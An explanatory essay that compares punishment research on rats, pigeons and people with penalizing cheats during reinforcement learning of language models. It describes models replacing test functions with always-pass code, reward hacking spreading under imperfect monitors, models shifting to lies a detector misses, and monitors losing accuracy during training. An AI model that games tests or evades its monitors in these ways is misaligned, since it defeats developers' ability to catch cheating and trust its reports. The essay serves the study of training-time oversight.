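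Moffitt, considering whether the laboratory findings apply to juvenile courts, illustrates the second explanation with a boy who steals a car. The boy enjoys driving it, takes a busy street with many police, cooperates when an officer stops him, and gets a fine. The fun came right after the theft, but the fine came closest to his cooperation and choice of street, so the next time he steals a car he may be less likely to cooperate or to drive on busy streets.

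If delay weakens punishment by making it unclear which response caused the shock, a signal that marks the response should restore the effect. Fleishman, Tedford and Perkins (1970) tested this in *The effect of delay of punishment on choice behavior*, using 24 rats and two levers. Both levers earned a reward after 30 seconds, but pressing the one a rat preferred now also brought a shock. One group received the shock immediately, a second received it after 24 seconds, and a third had the same delay with a signal between the press and the shock. The rats with the unsignaled delay moved away from their preferred lever significantly less than the other two groups. The rats with the signal moved away about as much as those shocked immediately.

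Liley and colleagues also added a light above the lever that came on when the rat chose the larger reward and stayed on until the shock. This signal significantly reduced the effect of the delay in both sexes.

These results don't quite prove that the rats had been in doubt. A signal that regularly comes before a shock becomes unpleasant, so the signal itself may have served as an immediate punisher. Fleishman and colleagues gave a fourth group 40 pairings of signal and shock before the test. These rats did no better than the third group, which first met the signal during the test. But the test lasted 120 choices, so the third group had plenty of time to learn what the signal meant.

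Delay also appears to weaken a shock that the animal expects. In the version without the light, Liley and colleagues' rats moved less while waiting after pressing the punished lever than after pressing the safe one. They had evidently learned which lever led to the shock, yet they chose it more often as the delay grew. Solinas and colleagues' rats had only one working lever, and a flashing light signaled that food would now come with shock, so they probably had little doubt about the cause. I doubt that a single explanation accounts for these experiments. Uncertainty about the cause probably matters most while an animal is still learning, and the lower weight it gives to delayed events remains after it has learned.

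People can be unsure which response is punished even without a delay. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 167 people click on two planets to earn points. One click in five on one planet brought up a pirate ship, which stayed on screen for six seconds and then took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet sometimes brought up a harmless ship. The pirate ship appeared 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds after the click, depending on the group, and this made no significant difference to how well people learned to avoid the punished planet.

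The range of delays was narrow, and the loss itself came seconds after the click in every group. Only 34 of the 167 participants clearly avoided the planet that led to losses before the experimenters explained the rule. The others disliked losing points and knew which ship took them, but had not worked out which planet brought that ship. After reading the explanation, 92 more switched to the safe planet and 41 did not. The 92 had needed to know which planet caused their losses, and a shorter delay had not taught them this.

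Spoken instructions can help people as the light helped the rats. Moffitt cites several studies in which such instructions made a delayed punishment more effective by making it more vivid and certain. Moffitt suggests that a judge or police officer should describe the offense and its link to the penalty when imposing it. Punishment may also work after longer delays in young children than in rats. In *Effects of delayed time-out on problem behavior of preschool children* (2019), four children who hit others, broke things or ignored rules received a time-out some time after the misbehavior. All four misbehaved less, and three still misbehaved only rarely when the time-out came 90 to 120 seconds late. A study of four children shows only that a time-out can work after such a delay.

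Many acts take time, so a punisher can arrive before the act is over. Moffitt cites Aronfreed and Reber (1965) and two other studies for the finding that, in a chain of actions such as stealing, punishment near the beginning works much better than punishment after the end. Early punishment comes before the thief has the reward, and it punishes the step that makes all the later ones possible.

### One score for a thousand tokens

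Elapsed time does not weaken a penalty in basic GRPO, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A mistake in the first line gets the same penalty as one in the last, however long the rollout took. Some other reinforcement learning methods give less weight to rewards that come many steps after an action, which creates something like a delay gradient.

Doubt about the cause does have a counterpart. Researchers call the difficulty of determining which parts of a rollout deserve credit or blame for its score the credit assignment problem. Suppose a model writes a program of 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them replace the test function with one that always passes. The monitor flags the program, and its advantage drops to −0.58, as in the earlier example with sixteen rollouts. All 1,000 tokens get −0.58, including the 980 that played no part in replacing the test function.

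Training can still work because the other rollouts sort out much of the blame. In that example, four correct programs had an advantage of +1.73 each, and eleven failed ones had −0.58, the same as the cheat. If the rollouts are about equally long, the pushes on a line of code that several of them share roughly add up:

- A line that occurs in all sixteen programs gets a total of zero, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero.
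- A line that occurs in the cheat and the four correct programs gets about +6.3.
- The line that replaces the test function occurs only in the cheat and gets −0.58.
- A harmless line that happens to occur only in the cheat and the eleven failures gets about −6.9.

The harmless line in the last case is punished by accident, like the boy's cooperation with the police. Such accidents tend to cancel out over many problems if the line also appears in good programs. But if a harmless habit nearly always accompanies cheating, the software can't use the scores to separate the two. The sums are also only approximate, because the effect on a token depends on the text before it.

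A rollout's length in tokens matters, although its duration does not. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a longer rollout gets a smaller share of the penalty. Padding a program from 200 tokens to 1,000 therefore cuts the share that falls on the 20 cheating tokens from 10 percent to 2 percent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this averaging favors long answers among the wrong ones, and proposed removing it.

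Spreading a penalty across the whole response can also help. In experiments from December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda used a monitor that made no mistakes and compared penalizing the flagged rollouts with discarding them. When they discarded the cheats, the model increasingly replaced the test function in programs that were otherwise correct, and about 0.9 percent of test answers ended up as cheats. With penalties, cheating stayed at about zero. A likely reason is that the penalty on each cheat also fell on the code that replaced the function, which made that code rarer in correct programs too. When the monitor often flags honest programs, though, spreading the penalty makes good code less likely.

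### Penalties on single steps

A bridging signal marks the response that led to the shock. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a score for each step, so that training can lower the probability of the bad step and leave the rest alone.

One way to get such scores is to stop the rollout at several points and have the model finish it many times from each. If 8 of 10 continuations succeed from just before a step, but only 2 of 10 succeed from just after it, the step has lowered the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2 and gets a score of −0.6. Harmless steps barely change the chance of success and get a score near zero. This method requires the model to generate extra text.

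Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Segment Policy Optimization* and scored stretches of text instead of whole answers. On a test of school mathematics problems, their models were 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than models trained with GRPO or an older method. On harder problems with longer answers, the advantage over GRPO was 7 to 11 points. The scores reward good stretches as well as penalizing bad ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better-aimed penalties.

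Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied the penalties alone in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They found that penalizing every token of a wrong answer can slow the rise in probability of correct answers to the same problem, or even make them less likely, because right and wrong answers share much of their reasoning. They then used the correct answers to find the tokens responsible and reduced the penalty on those. With this change, models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did consistently better on mathematics tests.

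Another approach is to train a second model to score each step. This takes less computation at the time of use, but it helps only if the scores are sound, and the model in training can exploit them. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues found that training collapsed almost at once when they valued each step by the sum of its score and all later scores. When they used the lowest of those scores instead, the model did about as well as one trained on final answers alone, in about 30 percent as many training steps.

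All three experiments concern mistakes in mathematics. Unlike a mistake, a cheat raises the chance of passing the tests. If the software scores each step by how often its continuations pass, the step that replaces the test function gets a high score. So the score must also include the monitor's penalty, and the penalty must exceed the reward from cheating, just as when the whole rollout gets one score.

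With step scores, a developer could also punish a cheat at its start. A model writes the code for a cheat one token at a time and reaches the later tokens only through the earlier ones, so lowering the probability of the line that begins the false test function is enough to prevent the rest of it. For the children in the early studies, timing determined whether the punisher came before or after the reward. A model receives both at once in a single number, so the only advantage of an early penalty would be that it targets the cheat more precisely.

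### When the first penalty comes late

A different kind of delay arises when a model learns to cheat and nobody notices at first. By the time developers add a monitor, the model may have earned thousands of rewards for cheating. Each penalty then comes right after the rollout it punishes, but the first penalty comes long after the cheating began. Moffitt expected a similar delay to matter for young offenders, and cited animal experiments in which punishment worked less well on responses that had earned larger or more frequent rewards.

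No published experiment seems to have varied only the delay between response and punisher in a language model. Wong and colleagues' monitors were running before the model discovered the loophole, so their results show how well penalties prevent a habit but provide little evidence about how well they remove an established one.

Cheating may be harder to suppress if the penalty starts late, after cheating has become common. If 95 percent of a model's answers are cheats, and this share is the same for every problem, about 44 percent of groups of sixteen contain only cheats (0.95 to the power of 16). GRPO compares rollouts only with others in the same group, so penalizing every rollout in such a group has no effect. In Rad and colleagues' simplified equation, bad outputs also decline about 28 times more slowly when they make up 95 percent of outputs than when they make up 50 percent, if the difference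 in advantage is the same.

The model may also have become worse at honest work in the meantime. If honest attempts succeed only 5 percent of the time, the break-even penalty for the 90 percent accurate monitor is about 3.6, so the standard penalty of 3 is no longer enough to make honest work yield more reward than cheating. A developer could test this by saving copies of the model when it cheats on, say, 10, 50 and 95 percent of its answers, and then training each copy with the same monitor and penalty.

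## How often the response is punished

Azrin and Holz recommended punishing every response if possible. Three years before their chapter, they had tested punishing only some responses. In *Fixed-Ratio Punishment*, Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963) kept pigeons pecking for food on a variable-interval schedule and gave a shock after every nth peck. This arrangement, called fixed-ratio punishment, is continuous if n is 1 and intermittent if n is larger.

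Shocking only some pecks suppressed pecking more slowly and less completely than shocking every peck. The pecking rate depended heavily on the number of pecks per shock, and also on the strength of the shock and the hunger of the birds. In a 1966 study of 24 rats, Camp, Raymond and Church likewise found that responding fell more when they punished a larger share of responses.

On a fixed-ratio schedule, every nth peck is shocked, so the first n − 1 pecks after a shock are safe. At first, the pigeons sped up between one shock and the next, whereas a bird that could count would peck fast right after a shock and slow down as the next one approached. Later they settled into a steady, lower rate, and the steadiness did not depend on n, the shock or their hunger. They evidently learned that pecks sometimes bring shocks, but not which pecks were safe.

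### How many shocks it takes

Rare punishment can look weak simply because the animal receives fewer shocks for the same number of responses. If three shocks are enough to stop a rat from pressing a lever, it stops after three presses when every press brings a shock, and after 48 when only every sixteenth does. To find out whether rare shocks are less effective, an experimenter has to count the shocks as well as the presses.

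Beecroft, Kruger and Fisher, in *Reward-punishment relationships* (1969), counted both. They trained 64 hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then tested each rat in a single session with one of sixteen combinations of food and shock. The shock was 0.4 milliamperes and lasted one second. The session ended when a rat had not pressed for 1,000 seconds. Each figure below is the average number of presses for four rats, with the average number of shocks in parentheses:

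| | Food for every press | Food for every 2nd press | Food for every 4th press | No food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock for every press | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 4 (4) | 4 (4) |
| Shock for every 4th press | 14 (4) | 15 (4) | 11 (3) | 22 (5) |
| Shock for every 16th press | 102 (6) | 168 (10) | 177 (11) | 48 (3) |
| No shock | 234 | 397 | 920 | 234 |

Each shock was as effective when rats were shocked for every fourth press as when they were shocked for every press. In both conditions, about four shocks were enough, and no rat took more than seven. When only every sixteenth press brought a shock and food was still available, half of the rats took more than seven shocks. Each shock was therefore less effective, perhaps because the rats could earn up to fifteen pellets between shocks.

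The last column is an exception. Without food, rats stopped after about three shocks even when only every sixteenth press brought one. Beecroft and colleagues suggested that intermittent punishment is weaker than continuous punishment only while the response still earns a reward. The averages are rough because the groups were small and results varied a lot within them. The rats that got food and a shock for every sixteenth press made anywhere from 32 to 373 presses. The session ended once a rat stopped, so the experiment can't show whether pressing would have recovered the next day.

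Other experimenters gave the shocks on an interval schedule. In a 1968 experiment, 33 rats pressed a lever for milk. Over a wide range of shock strengths, the rats pressed less when shocks were more frequent. Their pressing also slowed during each 30-minute session.

Ratio and interval schedules differ in how much an animal can reduce its shocks by slowing down. On a ratio schedule where every tenth press brings a shock, a rat that presses half as often gets half as many shocks. On an interval schedule where the first press after each minute brings a shock, a rat that slows from 30 presses a minute to 15 still gets nearly one shock a minute, so the share of its presses that bring a shock roughly doubles, from about one in thirty to one in fifteen.

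### Thinning punishment for people who injure themselves

Punishing every response requires constant supervision, so clinicians want to know whether they can punish less often once the behavior has become less frequent. Lerman, Iwata and colleagues studied this in adults with intellectual disabilities who hit or bit themselves (*Effects of Intermittent Punishment on Self-Injurious Behavior*, 1997). Therapists may consider punishment when they cannot identify or control what reinforces the self-injury, or cannot find another reinforcer that competes with it.

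The therapists first responded to every instance of self-injury with a time-out or brief physical restraint, which reduced the behavior. With four adults, they then switched to an interval schedule, on which they punished only the first instance after two to five minutes. Self-injury stayed low for only two of them. Beecroft and colleagues' rats got intermittent shocks from the start of punishment, while these adults had first been punished for every instance. That history may have helped the two whose self-injury stayed low, but it was not enough for the other two.

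### Mild and frequent or severe and rare

If punishing every response is impractical, a more severe punisher might make up for the responses that go unpunished. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with 267 people from 24 countries in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment sensitivity*. Participants played a version of the planets-and-pirates game that Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues had used when they varied the delay. A click on either of two planets earned 100 points half the time. After some practice, clicks on one planet also began to attract pirates.

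For 134 people, 40 percent of clicks on that planet brought pirates, who took 10 percent of the player's points. For the other 133, 10 percent of clicks brought pirates, who took 40 percent of the points. In both groups, players lost an average of 4 percent of their points per click on the planet. Each click also earned an average of 50 points, so players with more than 1,250 points lost more than they gained on average, ignoring a shield they could sometimes buy.

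People avoided the planet more when the losses were mild and frequent, even though the rare, severe losses were slightly worse in total. Four losses of 10 percent in a row take 34 percent of a player's points, while one severe loss takes 40 percent. The difference between the groups was modest, explaining about 6 percent of the variation in avoidance.

Zeng and colleagues then sorted the players into three groups by their behavior. Seventy learned from experience to avoid the planet, 126 avoided it only after the experimenters explained which planet attracted the pirates, and 71 largely failed to avoid it even then. Frequent losses increased the share who learned from experience. Within each of the three groups, the frequency of losses made no significant difference. Zeng and colleagues concluded that frequency matters because it changes how many people work out which planet is responsible.

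The last comparison is weaker than it sounds because Zeng and colleagues defined the types by how much people avoided the planet, so people of the same type could not differ much in avoidance, whatever their losses. The players' own ratings are better evidence. All three types disliked the losses about equally and knew which ship caused them, but before the explanation, only the people who avoided the planet had worked out that clicking on it brought the ship. Most of the 128 people who played again six months later were of the same type as before, so the ability to learn from such losses seems fairly stable.

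A player who suffers a loss after 40 percent of clicks has four times as many chances to connect the planet with the pirates as one who suffers a loss after 10 percent. A more severe loss may hurt more, but it doesn't help the player tell which click caused it.

### Detection rate as the frequency of punishment

In language model training, the detection rate corresponds to punishment frequency. A monitor that flags a tenth of all cheats resembles a ratio schedule of 10, because the number of penalties grows with the number of cheats. Unlike that schedule, the monitor might flag two cheats in a row and then miss thirty.

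According to the break-even formula, a larger penalty can make up for a lower detection rate. If there are no false alarms, only the product of the two matters, so a penalty of 30 applied to a tenth of cheats should work as well as a penalty of 3 applied to all of them. It does not in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

The earlier example of four correct programs, eleven failures and one cheat shows why. The penalties in this table all average 3 per cheat:

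| Detection rate | Penalty | Advantage if flagged | Advantage if missed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | −0.58 | n/a | −0.58 |
| 40% | 7.5 | −2.74 | +1.48 | −0.20 |
| 20% | 15 | −3.58 | +1.48 | +0.47 |
| 10% | 30 | −3.80 | +1.48 | +0.95 |

With the two rarer penalties, training makes cheating more common on average, although the expected reward for a cheat is the same in every row. A very large penalty also increases the spread of rewards in its group, which cancels most of its effect. In a group of sixteen, no advantage can fall below −3.87, so in this example a monitor that catches less than about 28 percent of cheats cannot stop cheating, however large the penalty.

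The limit is higher on problems that the model can't solve. If the other fifteen attempts all fail, a missed cheat has an advantage of +3.87, and the largest possible penalty brings a flagged one to −3.87, so the monitor has to catch more than half of the cheats. These figures assume no false alarms and one cheat per group, which is usual while cheating is rare. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the spread do not have this limit.

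Mild, frequent penalties thus work better than severe, rare ones in GRPO, as they did in the planets game, but for a different reason. The players needed repeated losses to work out what was causing them, while GRPO limits how much a single penalty can change the model.

### Monitors that err at random

Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of the monitor. They used simulated monitors that were right 90, 70 or 50 percent of the time and erred at random, with ten runs at each accuracy level and a penalty of 3.

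Models cheated less when the simulated monitor was more accurate, and they solved more problems after training. Wong and colleagues found that the increase in solved problems was consistent with the expected rewards, which are higher for honest attempts with the 90 percent accurate monitor but higher for cheating with the 70 percent one.

False alarms slow learning even when the model never cheats. Suppose a quarter of honest attempts succeed, and the monitor wrongly flags 30 percent of all attempts. A flagged correct program earns 0.5, the same as an unflagged failure, and a flagged failure earns −2.5. Correct programs still earn 3 more than failed ones on average, so the direction of learning is unchanged. But the false alarms increase the spread of rewards, which shrinks the average difference in advantage between correct and failed programs by about 31 percent. With 10 percent false alarms,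 it shrinks by about 18 percent. Individual updates also become noisier, since many make a correct program less likely.

Most monitors give each rollout a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a rollout is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more cheats but also flags more honest work. For example, one of Wong and colleagues' judges had a break-even penalty of about 3.1. If a lower threshold caught 85 percent of cheats with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the break-even penalty would fall to 2.6.

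Wong and colleagues set the thresholds of their probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to give false alarm rates of 1, 5 or 10 percent. The lower thresholds, which produced more false alarms, suppressed cheating better. When the monitors caught few cheats, penalties did not reduce cheating, and it could spread without the model first becoming harder to catch. The paper recommends accepting a high false alarm rate in exchange for a high detection rate.

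The results from December 2025 looked different. Wong, Engels and Nanda ran each condition only three times, for 200 steps instead of 400. Models learned better with more accurate monitors, but cheating had no statistically significant relation to monitor accuracy. In most runs, cheating either stayed near zero or broke out and reached 40 to 60 percent of answers. It broke out in one of the three runs with a simulated monitor that was 90 percent accurate and in none of the three with a probe, although the probe was only about 80 percent accurate during training.

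This suggested that a probe might detect something more useful than the correct label, such as an early sign of cheating. In 2026, with ten runs per condition, most runs with a standard probe or judge ended in reward hacking. Three runs are too few to judge an all-or-nothing outcome. If a monitor fails in half of all runs, three runs will still all be clean one time in eight. The probes and the length of training also changed between the two sets of experiments, so luck may be only part of the explanation.

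### Penalizing cheats or discarding them

A developer can discard a flagged rollout instead of penalizing it, so that it has no influence on the update. This seems safer when the monitor makes mistakes, because a wrongly flagged program is wasted but not penalized. However, discarding a cheat only prevents the update from reinforcing it, and does not make cheating less likely.

In the example of sixteen attempts, with a monitor that catches 90 percent of cheats, discarding the flagged attempts gives cheating an average advantage of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.48, or about +0.15, so cheating still becomes more common, but more slowly. With a penalty of 3, the average is 0.9 × (−0.58) + 0.1 × 1.48, or about −0.37, and cheating declines. On problems where all honest attempts fail, a penalty of 3 does no better than discarding, since it also leaves the flagged cheat with an advantage of zero.

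Discarding flagged cheats is closer to extinction than to punishment. It withholds the reward, as an experimenter withholds food, but cheats that the monitor misses still earn the full reward. Discarding with an imperfect monitor therefore leaves cheating reinforced on an intermittent schedule.

The 2025 experiments mostly fit this account. Across all levels of monitor accuracy, cheating rose above 20 percent in four runs with discarding and one with penalties. A language model used as the judge caught about 85 to 95 percent of cheats but raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was low. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, whereas two of the three runs with discarding ended in reward hacking.

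Discarding flagged rollouts can also fail because it shrinks the batch. In one of the 2025 runs, a probe came to flag more than half of all rollouts. The few cheats it missed then made up a larger share of the remaining rollouts, and the model learned from them.

Discarding flagged code interferes with learning less than penalizing it does. In 2025, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties from equally accurate monitors. When a monitor wrongly flags good code, a penalty pushes the model away from writing such code, whereas discarding it leaves the model with less to learn from.

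In the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues recommend discarding with probes, but for a different reason. Penalties based on a probe can change the model's internal activity in ways that make the probe less accurate, and discarding prevented this. It did not prevent cheating, because the model could still learn to favor cheats the probe had missed from the start. Discarding had no benefit for judges. The choice therefore depends on whether a developer is more worried about cheating in this run or about damaging a probe needed later.

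### When the misses follow a pattern

Real monitors miss some kinds of cheat more often than others, but a simulated monitor with random errors misses every kind equally often, so the model can't gain by switching from one kind to another. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy matched or outperformed probes and judges that were at least as accurate before training.

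Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, clearly show how misleading the average can be. They built about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks about something in the model's instructions, such as whether an app has had any problems recently. Each conversation has a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the instructions. A lie detector uses a language model's internal activity to flag answers that seem deceptive.

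The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of human raters. Cheap raters prefer lies when they don't notice them, and expensive raters can recognize a lie. When the detector flags an answer, an expensive rater checks it. This leads to three rewards:

- 2 for a lie that the detector misses,
- 1 for a truthful answer,
- −1 for a lie that the detector catches.

Since an expensive rater checks every flagged answer, false alarms cost the company money but do not lower the reward for telling the truth. If the detector catches a share d of lies, a lie earns on average

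2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

The average reward for lying is less than 1, the reward for telling the truth, when d, the fraction of lies detected, is greater than one third. The detectors in the experiment caught between about 35 and 99.8 percent of lies, depending on the threshold, so telling the truth should have earned more reward on average in nearly every run.

Cundy and Gleave used these rewards to simulate which of two answers the raters would choose. The simulated raters chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73 percent of the time. Cundy and Gleave report 5 percent for a detected lie, but their formula gives about 12. They then trained a reward model to predict the raters' preferences and used its scores to train language models with GRPO. They did not use the detector in this last stage.

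When the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 percent of lies, training with GRPO usually produced models that lied in more than 85 percent of their answers. One model trained with a detector that caught 57 percent of lies lied in 93 percent of its answers. At that detection rate, the average reward for a lie is only about 0.3, compared with 1 for the truth.

This happens because the average includes lies the model can stop telling. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of lie, and a detector always catches six and never catches the other four. The detection rate is 60 percent, and the average lie earns 0.2, but a lie of any missed kind earns 2, twice as much as the truth. Training makes the detected kinds rarer and the missed kinds more common, until the missed kinds largely replace truthful answers too and the detector catches almost nothing.

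If the same detector missed lies at random, every kind of lie would earn 0.2 on average, and all ten would become rarer. The detection rate measured before training is the same in both cases. It remains a good guide throughout training if the misses are random, but if they follow a pattern, it applies only to the lies the model told at the start.

Azrin and colleagues' pigeons also faced a pattern they could have exploited, because a run of safe pecks followed every shock. They did not exploit it. The pecks were so alike that a pigeon would have had to count to find the safe ones. Animals do learn when punishment is off if a light or another cue marks those periods. Lies can differ from one another in ways that both the detector and the reward model respond to.

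### What kept the models honest

High detection rates produced honest models. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, one GRPO model lied in only 8 percent of its answers. Some undetected lies must still have received more reward than the truth, but there were probably too few for the reward model to learn what they had in common. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model, which learned the true rewards directly, deception was generally more common at a given detection rate, because the model imitated the raters more closely, including their mistakes.

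Strong KL regularization had a similar effect. This optional part of GRPO lowers the reward more the further the model's probabilities move from those of the original model. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies and the regularization was weak, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. Deception fell toward zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the regularization. When the detector caught about 90 percent of lies, the strength of the regularization mattered much less.

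The pull toward the reference model helped because that model was mostly honest. The pull would presumably be less useful against a behavior that the reference model already shows. It also limits how much a model can learn, and developers of reasoning models tend to keep it weak.

The training method also made a large difference. Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. DPO is off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it did not write during training. At realistic detection rates, DPO-trained models lied in less than 25 percent of their answers, and deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, rather than jumping suddenly as it did with GRPO.

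GRPO scores the model's own answers, so the model can learn by trial and error which lies are rewarded. DPO trains the model on one truthful and one deceptive answer per question, and the model never tries answers of its own. It can learn that raters sometimes prefer lies, but has much less opportunity to learn which lies they prefer. However, methods that learn from a model's own answers usually perform better.

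The exact thresholds may not carry over to other settings. The experiment used one set of conversations, simulated raters, and models of at most 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. It also did not measure how useful the answers were. Larger models could shift the result in either direction. Lie detectors tend to be more accurate on them, but the models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

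### Measuring detection during training

Wong and colleagues' real monitors also became less accurate during training. In three runs that used a language model as the judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. Three other judges not used in training were also 30 to 34 percent less accurate on the same model's answers, so replacing the judge halfway through would have recovered only part of the loss.

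The four judges were about equally accurate on a test set before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training and allowed less cheating. Models trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with the standard judge.

A monitor can also miss cheats because they differ from the examples used to build it. In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts. A probe caught 68 percent of these cheats in its own training data, but only about 30 percent of those that appeared as cheating became common. A developer who set the penalty using the 68 percent figure would have expected it to apply to more than twice as many cheats as it did.

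The relevant detection rate is therefore the one on the model's current answers. A developer can measure it by regularly having people, or a slower and more reliable test, check a random sample of rollouts, including ones the monitor passed. Checking only the flagged rollouts reveals false alarms but not misses. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one in use. In their experiment, many of the lies that escaped the detector still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but also caused more false alarms.

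## How strong the punisher is and whether it is raised gradually

Azrin and Holz advised making the punisher as intense as possible and starting at full intensity instead of building up to it. Almost all animal experiments support the first recommendation. Fewer experiments support the second, and psychologists have explained their results in different ways. Which explanation is correct matters for language models, because some explanations depend on an animal getting used to pain.

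### From no effect to complete suppression

In *Effects of Punishment Intensity During Variable-Interval Reinforcement* (1960), Azrin kept pigeons pecking for food and followed each peck with a brief shock. The stronger the shock, the more slowly the birds pecked. They settled into a fairly even rate rather than stopping and starting.

Hake and colleagues (1967), in *The effects of punishment intensity on squirrel monkeys*, also found that by raising the shock in small steps, they could hold monkeys' lever pressing for food at any rate between normal and none. The monkeys pressed least at the start of each session and then sped up somewhat.

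*Variable-interval punishment during variable-interval reinforcement*, by Filby and colleagues (1966), reported a more abrupt effect in rats. Three groups pressed for food that became available every 0.5, 1 or 3 minutes on average, and shocks became available on a separate schedule with the same average. Shocks of 0.2 and 0.4 milliamperes had little or no effect. At 0.6 milliamperes, nearly all the rats stopped pressing completely and showed no consistent recovery while the shocks continued.

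The schedule of shocks may explain part of the difference. Azrin's pigeons and the monkeys got a shock for every response, so they avoided one shock each time they held back a response. A rat shocked on an interval schedule avoids very few shocks by slowing down moderately. The steps between shock strengths were also large, and some strength between 0.4 and 0.6 milliamperes might have produced a moderate slowdown.

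As the shock grew stronger, some of Cohen's rats pressed less and less, while others stopped pressing within a narrow range of shock strengths. If every rat in a group stops abruptly but each at a different strength, the group's average still falls smoothly, so a smooth average is poor evidence that any one animal's pressing falls smoothly.

Solomon divided the effects of shock on rats, cats and dogs into four stages. The weakest shocks only rouse the animal and can serve as a cue or even a mild reward. Somewhat stronger shocks suppress the response for a while, after which it recovers fully. Still stronger shocks leave some lasting suppression, and the strongest stop the response permanently. The current needed for each stage varies. About 0.2 milliamperes was enough to suppress pressing in Cohen's rats when the shock immediately followed the press, but it did almost nothing to Filby and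 colleagues' rats. Solomon also cites an experiment in which albino rats resisted punishment better than hooded rats, another laboratory strain.

A stronger punisher does not make every animal avoid the punished response. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, gave 48 rats two levers that both earned food. Pressing one of them could also trigger a signal followed by shock. During training, the experimenters raised the shock more for rats that were not avoiding the punished lever. At the end, they still classed 33 of the 48 as insensitive to punishment. These rats pressed both levers somewhat less but did not avoid the punished one in particular.

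The insensitive rats feared the signal about as much as the others did, and they had worked no harder for food before the shocks began. They evidently disliked the shock but did not connect it with a particular lever, much like the people in the planets game who kept losing points.

### Starting at full strength

The best-known evidence that punishment suppresses behavior more when it starts strong comes from a 1963 study of pigeons by Azrin, Holz and Hake. When every peck brought an 80-volt shock from the start, the birds stopped pecking completely. When the shocks began weaker and increased gradually, the birds kept pecking even at 130 volts.

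Powell and colleagues (1969) compared three ways of introducing shock in *Continuous punishment of free-operant avoidance in the rat*. Their rats pressed a lever to postpone shocks that otherwise came at regular intervals. The experimenters then added a brief shock after every press and introduced it in one of three ways:

- at about a quarter of the strength of the shocks the rats were postponing, rising in steps of about the same size,
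- at about half that strength, then at the full strength,
- at the full strength from the beginning.

The rats in the first two groups moved up a step only once their pressing was stable. All the rats pressed less as the punishing shock grew stronger, even though pressing less brought them more of the shocks they had been postponing. Suppression was greatest when the punishing shock started strong. In the group that began at a quarter, half the rats needed a punishing shock stronger than the one they were postponing to meet the experimenters' criterion for suppression.

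This is close to a direct test, with two reservations. First, the rats were working to avoid shock rather than to get food, and punishment has irregular effects on responses that animals learned through shock. Second, the rats that started with weak shocks had also been through more sessions and more shocks by the time the shocks reached full strength, so either the gradual rise or the longer exposure could have made them more tolerant.

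Fontes and colleagues (2022) returned to the question with rats that could choose between two rewarded responses, one of them punished (*Effects of repeated exposure to escalating versus constant punishment intensity*). The rats shifted toward the unpunished response more when a constant, moderate shock was introduced than when the shock started weak and rose from session to session. But a moderate shock should have more effect than a weak one whatever happens later, so this difference doesn't show that the gradual rise itself weakens punishment. Showing that requires comparing rats at the same shock strength, after some have reached it gradually and others have started at it.

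Hake and colleagues came closer to that comparison by testing each monkey at the same shock strengths on the way up and on the way down. At a given strength, the monkeys pressed less when the shock had come down from a higher level than when it had risen from a lower one. They called this "behavioral inertia," meaning that the response rate at a new strength stays close to the rate at the previous one. The effect is weaker when the change in strength is larger. An abrupt start is a single large change from no shock, so it should reduce the rate more than a series of small changes would.

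Rats that pressed a lever for cocaine showed a similar effect in an experiment from 2021. The shock rose in half-hourly steps from 0.1 to 0.9 milliamperes, and the rats kept taking the drug for some time before almost stopping. When the experimenters tested them again, 0.1 milliamperes suppressed their drug use, although it had not the first time. One experience with the strong shock produced this change in every rat, to varying degrees. Shocks of the same strength that came regardless of what the rat did had no such effect. Fontes and colleagues also found some evidence that high intensities made lower ones more effective afterwards.

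Cohen also compared introducing severe shock gradually and abruptly, with both immediate and delayed shocks. The paper's abstract reports the strength needed at each delay but no advantage for either method.

### Getting used to shock or learning to work through it

The most obvious explanation for the weaker effect of a slowly rising shock is habituation, in which an animal reacts less to an event as it is repeated. A rat that has had a hundred mild shocks may find a slightly stronger one less unpleasant than a rat that has had none would.

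Another explanation is that the shock becomes a signal for food. When a weak shock fails to stop a rat from pressing, the rat gets both the shock and the food, often in that order. The shock then becomes somewhat less unpleasant, a process called counterconditioning. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues point out in their 2018 review that experimenters often produce this sequence by accident, because a shock through the floor arrives at once but a rat has to walk to the food tray to eat. A strong first shock would prevent this learning, because a rat that stops pressing never finds out that food follows shock.

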